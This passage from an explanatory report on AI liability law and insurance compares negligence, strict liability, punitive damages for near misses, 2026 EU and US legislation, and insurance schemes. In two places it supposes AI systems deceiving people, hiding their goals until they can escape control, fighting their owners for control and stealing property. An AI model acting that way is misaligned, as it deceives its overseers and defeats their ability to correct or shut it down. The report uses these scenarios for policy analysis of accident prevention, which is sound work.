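On the other hand, a strict standard of care gives developers a strong reason to adopt methods that others have invented. Once courts set the standard on the basis that safety costs $5 billion a unit, a developer still paying $10 billion a unit has to spend $53.0 billion to meet it. Switching to the cheaper method cuts that to $26.5 billion, so the developer saves slightly more than society gains. This may help explain a finding in *Environmental Liability Law and Induced Technical Change* (Endres, Rundshagen and Bertram,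 2008) that spillovers between firms distort the incentive to invent cleaner technology, but do so less under negligence than under strict liability if the negligence standard is strict enough.

Pollution rules also seem to affect what kind of method companies invent. US law once required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from their smoke. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable permits, which put a price on each tonne of sulphur dioxide. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2003) studied scrubber patents before and after the change. The earlier inventions made scrubbers cheaper to run, but there was little evidence that they helped scrubbers remove more pollution. Inventions from the 1990s did help scrubbers remove more. The number of patents had peaked before trading began, so the permits seem to have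 changed the direction of research rather than the amount.

A negligence rule with a fixed standard of care resembles the scrubber requirement, since a company that meets the standard gains nothing from reducing harm further. Strict liability resembles the price on sulphur. If AI research followed the same pattern, negligence would encourage cheaper ways to pass a familiar safety test, and strict liability would encourage methods that prevent accidents the test misses. But sulphur is much easier to measure than catastrophic risk, and a power company pays for its emissions every year, while an AI developer would pay only after an accident.

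### Does liability discourage useful inventions?

Liability can discourage innovation, sometimes at companies other than the ones facing lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sudden rise in liability risk for US companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers didn't change significantly. Implant makers depended on these suppliers, which had much to lose from lawsuits. A similar rise in liability risk for cloud companies or chip makers might lead them to avoid risky AI customers.

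*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, by Galasso and Luo, finds that lawsuits against leading device companies preceded a fall in new products both at the companies being sued and at others selling the same kind of device. The effect didn't spread to other kinds of device, and the companies kept patenting as much as before. By contrast, a third paper by the pair, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), finds that patenting of medical devices fell when US states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. This suggests that fear of lawsuits had been creating demand for better devices.

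None of these studies separates safer products from merely new ones, so a fall in innovation isn't necessarily a loss to society. Under negligence, a careful developer ignores the harm that remains. At the old price of safety, a project would cost the developer $46.1 billion and society $56.1 billion. The developer would go ahead if the project were worth $50 billion, leaving society $6.1 billion worse off. Strict liability with b = 1 would stop that project. At the lower price, the costs are $26.5 billion and $31.5 billion, so cheaper safety halves the range of harmful projects that would go ahead under negligence.

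Strict liability can also stop good projects, because developers don't keep all the benefits of what they build. Suppose a developer wants to release a free model that finds flaws in software. The release is worth $5 billion to the developer and $40 billion to the hospitals and companies that would use it to protect themselves. Even if the developer takes reasonable care, criminals would do $15 billion of expected harm with the model. Society would gain $30 billion, but under strict liability the developer would lose $10 billion and wouldn't release it. Under negligence, the developer wouldn't be liable for the harm, so it would gain $5 billion and release the model. This is Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence, and he thinks it will grow stronger as dangerous capabilities become widespread and defenders need access to them.

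A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, calls lost innovation the strongest argument against strict liability, but replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That reply works when customers pay for most of the benefits, but not when the model is free, unless a government pays the developer for those benefits.

### Damages for near misses

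Nobody can sue after human extinction, and some lesser disasters would cost more than any company could pay. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes making developers pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that suggest a catastrophe could easily have happened. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation. Weil would combine them with strict liability.

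Noema describes a near miss in which an AI system reveals that it isn't pursuing its users' goals, but does so in a way that lets them reprogram it or shut it down. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it could escape human control. The victims' losses in the near miss are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the developer's conduct was.

For example, suppose a developer worth $1,250 billion runs a 0.1 percent risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe and a 10 percent risk of a near miss that does $1 billion of harm. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 billion, of which the developer would bear only $1.25 billion. A court could make up the difference by adding about $1,000 billion in punitive damages to each near miss. The developer would then expect to pay about $100 billion, even if the catastrophe never happened. A method that halved both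 risks would be worth about $50 billion to the developer, compared with $0.7 billion without the punitive damages.

But the developer can't pay more than it has. In this example, the catastrophe would cost 80 times what the company is worth, so near misses have to be about 80 times as likely as the catastrophe. If they were only ten times as likely, the damages for each near miss would have to be about $10 trillion, which is more than the company is worth.

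The developer might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. A method that halved only the risk of near misses would save the developer about $50 billion in damages but save society $50 million, and society would get fewer warnings. Weil acknowledges this problem in a reply to readers. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. A court would need a good deal of technical evidence to judge how closely the two risks were connected.

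He also accepts that the proposal wouldn't work well if a danger gives no warning, or if developers don't expect one. The other obstacle he sees is that US courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. Legislatures could also announce it before the first accident, which courts can't do.

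The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar scheme in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson expects many near misses for each such disaster, and would set damages at

D = (M + H) · F^N

Here H is the harm to the victims (rather than the cost of a catastrophe), and M and F are numbers that legislators would choose, with M above zero and F above one. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

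- the system was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

If H and M are each $10 million and F is 3, an accident that meets three of the conditions costs the developer $540 million, and one that meets all eight costs $131 billion. A court wouldn't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, which is an advantage over Weil's approach, but the damages might be far too high or too low because F isn't based on the real danger.

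A response also titled *Foom Liability* says the scheme at first seemed like a near-total ban on AGI. It came to prefer the scheme to a pause or a ban, because whoever has to pay for the harm has a better reason than politicians to study the risks. Hanson designed the scheme partly for people who disagree about those risks, and developers will seldom pay under it if near misses are rare.

### Rivals the law can't reach

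Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, thought Hanson's rules could help if they applied worldwide. If they apply in only one country, they might slow its developers while rivals elsewhere carry on. In Polborn's model, where the most eager developer sets the risk for everyone, making the others more careful would not reduce that risk.

Liability can reach some foreign developers, because courts can often hear a case where the harm occurred, wherever the company is based. A foreign company that sells its systems in the United States or Europe usually has money there that a court could seize. A military laboratory or a company with no foreign customers may have no money there. But rivals don't always respond to one developer's caution by becoming more reckless. In the contest that Jensen and colleagues model, they can become slightly safer.

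Liability also leaves out some of the harm developers cause by racing. The Institute for Law & AI notes that when one lab catches up with the leaders, the leaders may move faster and take less care. A court could hardly make the lab that caught up pay for an accident at another company. Still, liability can slow a race even where fear of a shared disaster doesn't, as in Tan's model.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much to rely on liability. In Lawfare, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors suggested using liability mostly to fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the main problem, the risk that developers impose on other people. The calculations above support Weil's view for harms that a company could mostly pay for. They support Ramakrishnan's view for worldwide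 catastrophes, unless near misses are common and courts can recognise them.

### European law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will soon increase the developer's share, b, for some harms. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Victims will have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they won't have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if it appears likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer.

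The previous directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, at €70 million or more. The new one has no such cap, which matters most for large disasters. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to personal property or data. A company that lost money because an AI agent broke into its servers would have to rely on other laws. Manufacturers can also generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that could cover many failures of advanced AI.

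The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. The directive would have raised b by making claims easier to win. It would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence and, in some negligence cases, presume that carelessness caused an AI system's output.

### American law in December 2026

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither gives victims of a catastrophe a new right to sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is less than 0.0003 percent of the value of a $1,250 billion company. The penalties also don't grow with the harm, so neither law directly raises b by much.

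These laws may still raise the developer's share a little by making negligence easier to prove, since a victim could compare what a developer did with what it had promised. Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028, which could produce more evidence of whether a developer kept its promises.

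Two other California laws affect liability more directly. Ramakrishnan reports that AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that they aren't to blame because an AI system acted autonomously. This raises b by removing a possible defence, though victims must still prove the rest of their case. SB 243 lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, so it raises b for those injuries but not for catastrophes.

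Illinois also considered a law that would have lowered b. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would exempt a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that met these conditions and was careless but not reckless would owe victims nothing and would bear only its own losses. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic supported a different one, and quoted experts who thought SB 3444 unlikely to pass. The bill was still in committee in April 2026. No state or federal law of this kind appears to be in force.

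A model state law published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, would do the opposite. It would make developers of advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm (Future of Life Institute, 2026). A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it, would be responsible for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model for five years. That would discourage releases like the free flaw-finding model above. But the bill's exemptions for infrastructure providers and universities might prevent the kind of damage that Galasso and Luo found among implant makers. The bill also voids contracts that make someone else cover the developer's losses, so a developer couldn't use its bargaining power to pass its share to customers.

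Congress has considered several proposals but passed none. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the final version doesn't require proof of carelessness, it would raise b more than any existing US law, up to the limit of what the developer could pay. The Act would also leave states free to pass stronger laws. The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

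Other federal bills are narrower. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. A company's ability to pay doesn't limit a prison sentence, so criminal liability could deter managers even when damages wouldn't deter shareholders.

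The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would tie liability for a defective design to the state of safety research. Under the text on congress.wiki, a victim would generally have to prove that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the danger. Each time researchers found a safer design that developers could reasonably afford, victims could win cases they would previously have lost. Cheaper safety would then raise b as well as lower c. In the bought-safety model, starting from b = 0.1, a discovery that halved the price of safety and doubled the developer's share would cut the risk from 2 to 0.5 percent.

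## Does insurance make developers safer or shield them?

A developer that expects to owe damages can buy insurance to cover some of them. If the premium doesn't depend on how careful the developer is, the developer has less reason to prevent accidents, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. But insurers lose money when their customers cause accidents, so they have reason to charge careless customers more, inspect them or turn them away. Insurance can therefore lower or raise the developer's share of the harm, b.

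### What the premium depends on

In this example, the developer buys its own safety at $10 billion per unit, and a catastrophe would cause a total harm H of $5,000 billion. If the developer can pay for all the harm, b is 1 and the expected harm is $10 billion. If an insurer covers 90 percent of the harm for a fixed premium, extra safety saves the developer money only on the 10 percent it still bears, so b falls to 0.1 and the expected harm rises to $100 billion. If the insurer instead observes the developer's safety and charges exactly what it expects to pay out, every cut in risk lowers the premium by as much as it lowers the expected payout, and b is 1 again.

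The effect is different for a developer with only $50 billion to lose, whose share of the catastrophe's cost, b, is 0.01. If the government requires it to carry another $450 billion of insurance, at a premium that depends on its risk, b rises to 0.1, because the developer now pays through the premium for harm it could never have paid for in damages.

One formula covers both cases. Let R be what the developer itself would lose in a catastrophe and K what the insurer would pay. Let m be the fraction of any change in the expected payout that the premium reflects, from 0 for a fixed premium to 1 for an exact one. Then

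b = (R + m · K)/H

Insurance for losses the developer could have paid itself reduces R by K, so b falls unless m is 1. Insurance for losses beyond what the developer could have paid leaves R unchanged, so b rises unless m is 0. In the $450 billion example, b would still rise to 0.055 if the insurer noticed only half of each safety improvement.

The same policy can shield a developer from the cost of smaller accidents and give it more reason to prevent larger ones. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has $10 billion of cover and m is one half. Insurance lowers the start-up's share of the cost of a $1 billion accident from 100 to 50 percent, but raises its share of an $11 billion accident from 9 to 55 percent.

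### A discount for safer methods

Expected harm in the model is c/b, so raising b from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts it from $1,000 billion to $100 billion. If researchers then halve the price of safety, expected harm falls by another $50 billion. Without the insurance, the same research would have cut it by $500 billion.

The developer, on the other hand, gains more from the research once it has the insurance. At b = 0.01, halving the price of safety was worth only $1.5 billion to it. With the required cover, it saves $13.0 billion:

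- its premium falls from $9.0 billion to $4.5 billion
- its safety spending falls from $23.0 billion to $15.0 billion
- its expected loss of its own assets falls from $1.0 billion to $0.5 billion

The developer would therefore fund a $10 billion research programme that it would have refused before. The insurer may also want to fund research, because it keeps any savings until it next adjusts the premium.

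The insurance requirement also stops some projects. It raises the developer's own cost of building the system from $10 billion to $33.0 billion, so the developer would drop a project worth $20 billion. Without insurance, the developer would go ahead with that project, at an expected cost to society of $1,000 billion.

### When do insurers reduce harm?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm only if companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but the company didn't fund the paper.

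Trout sees little room for improvement where accidents hurt a company's own customers, who already punish unsafe products, and much more where accidents are rare, large and hurt outsiders. Preventing such accidents gives an AI developer no reliable advantage over its rivals, and one developer's accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation. He adds that the developer willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

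Trout was surprised that developers' inability to pay was not the main problem insurance could solve. He estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. When he wrote, he thought a sudden bill of that size might bankrupt Anthropic or OpenAI, but the largest technology companies could easily pay it. Anthropic's cash would now cover it too.

The $20 billion limit also restricts what premiums can do. For the developer with $50 billion to lose, cover of that size would raise b only from 0.010 to 0.014, and the expected harm would fall from $1,000 billion to $714 billion. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, the same cover would add 0.02 percentage points to any developer's share. Private insurance would therefore have to rely mainly on inspections, safety rules and research to make large developers much safer. One advantage an insurer has here is that it has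 no stake in which of its customers wins the race.

Trout also looks at what leads insurers to make this effort. Applied to frontier AI, his main conditions look like this:

| What helps insurers reduce harm | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|
| A few large customers, which are cheaper to monitor than many small ones | Yes |
| Losses so large that the insurer can't wait to learn from claims | Yes |
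| Dangers that the insurer can identify, even without exact odds | Partly |
| Clear and strict liability | Not under current US law |
| An insurer that keeps most of the benefit of its own safety research | Only if governments help to create one |

Monitoring can work well when these conditions hold. Trout cites a US study in which drivers who let their insurers monitor them were safer than average to begin with and then became 30 percent safer. But insurers can save money by helping customers avoid blame. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hid damning information about security failures, which reduced the customer's liability and left everyone else in more danger.

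This is one reason Trout wants liability to be strict, limited and exclusive for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. If liability is strict, hiding evidence of carelessness achieves less, so preventing accidents becomes the better investment. If it is exclusive, victims claim only from the developer, not from a cloud company or an insurer that gave safety advice. The developer's insurer then gets the full benefit of preventing the accident.

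Limited liability caps what the developer owes, which makes the risk small enough to insure. But like a company's limited assets, the cap also lowers b, the developer's share of the costs, and weakens its reason to contain a very large disaster. The proposal therefore works best if the precautions that prevent a $20 billion accident also prevent much larger ones. Trout expects some overlap, even between the precautions that prevent insurable catastrophes and those that prevent human extinction.

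He doubts that developers would buy this cover voluntarily, because overconfident companies buy too little insurance. He would therefore make it compulsory, preferably through the insurer that the developers jointly own. He would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company, because the parent would still bear the risk.

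### Fuel tanks and oil wells

The best evidence on how premiums affect accidents comes from petrol stations. Their underground tanks corrode and leak into the water supply. More than 30 US states have run public funds that help pay for the clean-up, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*. These funds seldom charge more for a tank that is likely to leak, whereas private insurers usually do.

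Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used 14 years of data on individual gas stations to study how leaks changed when a state closed its clean-up fund and station owners had to buy private insurance. The working-paper version (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. Over eight years, it prevented more than 3,000 leaks in one state and saved over $400 million in clean-up costs and environmental damage, or roughly $130,000 per leak. Lower premiums for safer tanks gave owners a reason to close or replace bad tanks before they leaked.

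The result shows that raising m from a low value to a high one can prevent accidents. But an insurer can check a tank's age and material and learn from thousands of earlier leaks, while it has no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

Insurance can also work where fines fail. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) found that small tank owners could escape a fine after a leak by declaring bankruptcy, and that firms ignored rules requiring better risk management.

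A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to buy private coverage for environmental damage that would cost more than their assets were worth. The American Economic Association explains that insurers set the premium according to a producer's ability to pay for damage and its safety record. The law therefore resembles the model's $450 billion requirement, on a much smaller scale.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small firms, which had been best able to avoid liability through bankruptcy, produced less and did substantially less environmental damage. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests it may have been worth less than the harm it caused.

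A similar rule for AI would probably also drive out small developers. Their exit would reduce the danger in Gan's model but could increase it in Polborn's. The rule would have little effect on a company whose assets already exceed the coverage insurers will offer.

### How nuclear operators insure each other

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957, sets out how the US nuclear industry pays for accidents too large for one operator to cover. Each plant site carries roughly $500 million in private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the two layers together provide about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, so victims bear the rest unless Congress votes to pay.

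Suppose a nuclear accident does $10 billion of harm to outsiders. The plant's own insurer pays the first $500 million, and reactor operators across the industry split the remaining $9.5 billion at $100 million per reactor. If the plant's operator has only one reactor, it pays 1 percent of the harm, although it also loses its plant. Its competitors pay $9.4 billion. If the harm is $200 billion, the industry pays about 8 percent and the public bears the other $184 billion.

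Operators' contributions to the pool don't depend on how safe their plants are. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that Congress added the pool in 1975, but operators built no effective system for policing each other until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The private insurer that already covered the plants inspected them and adjusted its premiums for safety, but the accident still happened. We can't tell how many accidents there would have been without the insurer.

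After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators realised that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure. It once forced out the chief executive of a plant owner by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Operators also set up a mutual insurer, which accepts only members of the institute and bases premiums partly on the institute's inspections. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of an industry regulating itself, but says it depends on the government's power to revoke licences.

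Suppose three AI developers form a pool and agree to split the cost of a $300 billion accident equally. If each could have paid the whole bill, pooling cuts the responsible developer's share from the full cost to one third of it. If each has only $100 billion, the responsible developer loses all of it with or without the pool, but victims receive $300 billion instead of $100 billion.

In both cases, an accident at one company now costs each of its rivals $100 billion, so they have more reason to give away safety methods and to report a reckless competitor. But as in Tan's race, a developer that expects a rival to cause the accident anyway would owe the same even if it held back. A pool restrains that developer only if it charges careless members more or can expel them.

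### The AI insurance market in late 2026

Insurers are mostly moving away from AI risk. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude it. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, and most businesses hadn't checked whether they were still covered, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

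Cover for AI catastrophes was limited even before these changes. Trout explains that ordinary policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap what the insurer pays for any one mistake, however many people sue over it.

When an insurance policy excludes a loss, the policyholder bears it. This raises b if the policyholder is a developer that can afford the damages. A business that uses the developer's model and has such an exclusion in its own policy has reason to demand an indemnity, a promise that the developer will cover certain losses. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed indemnities with no upper limit. Where customers hold these indemnities, they move losses back to the developer, whose choices determine how safe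 the model is.

The large developers have little insurance for their size. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.02 percent of OpenAI's recent valuation. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, said that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes losses for many customers at once.

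Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) says that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves. Anthropic's prospectus warns that even the insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). So insurance currently does little to shield the largest developers from the costs of a catastrophe or to make them safer.

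Start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo, Trout's own employer, and established companies such as Munich Re are selling new insurance policies specifically for AI. When Trout surveyed these policies in 2025, they covered only small and medium-sized product failures. The policies may help buyers recognise a reliable product, but customers already give developers a reason to prevent such failures.

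Insurers will also need new ways to measure safety. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk. She says standard cybersecurity measures didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. If she is right, m would be close to zero for most AI accidents when an insurer gives discounts for those measures.

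EconoFact expects AI insurance to face the same problems as cyber insurance. Insurers had little data on past attacks, the attacks kept changing, and judging a customer's security could require intrusive access to its systems. Cover became easier to buy as incidents accumulated. Waiting for incidents is a poor way to learn about catastrophes, so EconoFact suggests that rules on disclosing AI risks and incidents could help insurers price more of the risks.

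Some people also want to expand AI insurance for economic reasons. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to build a larger US market, which he hopes will speed up the use of AI. Whether more cover would also make AI safer depends on how closely premiums reflect safety.

### Bonds, deposits and public insurance

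A catastrophe bond could raise money from investors outside the insurance industry. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a trust and earn extra interest, but lose the money if a specified disaster happens. An AI developer could pay the interest on a similar bond, and the money in the trust would go to victims if the disaster happened.

Suppose the bond is for $20 billion and investors think there is a 2 percent chance of the specified accident each year. They would want at least $400 million a year in extra interest. If the developer adopted a safer method and investors came to believe the chance was only 1 percent, it could save $200 million a year on its next bond. The rate would stay fixed until that bond was issued, so the developer could become less careful in the meantime without paying more. Investors might demand a much higher rate,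 because an AI catastrophe could also ruin their other investments.

A government could instead require developers to deposit money in advance, as Tan proposes. A locked deposit would protect victims from a bankrupt developer's other creditors, but it would barely change b if the owners would lose the same money in a catastrophe anyway. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, which is less than Anthropic already holds.

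Theory doesn't clearly favour either deposits or insurance. Trout cites research suggesting that a minimum level of assets may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be. AI developers have some control over both, because they can test a system before release and shut it down afterwards.

For disasters that private insurers can't cover, Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium based on risk. For extinction, the premium would in effect be a tax on risk, and the government could spend the revenue on safety. Such a tax could raise b far above the limit set by a company's assets. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, a full premium would be $10 billion at a 0.01 percent risk and $800 billion at a 0.8 percent risk.

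But governments have a poor record of pricing risk. Trout notes that the US programmes for nuclear accidents and terrorism charge essentially flat rates, and that the federal flood insurance programme has struggled to set prices. Nobody could tell from past AI catastrophes whether a developer's risk was 0.01 or 0.8 percent. The premium would depend on safety evaluators' judgement, and a developer could save up to $790 billion by persuading them that its system was safe.
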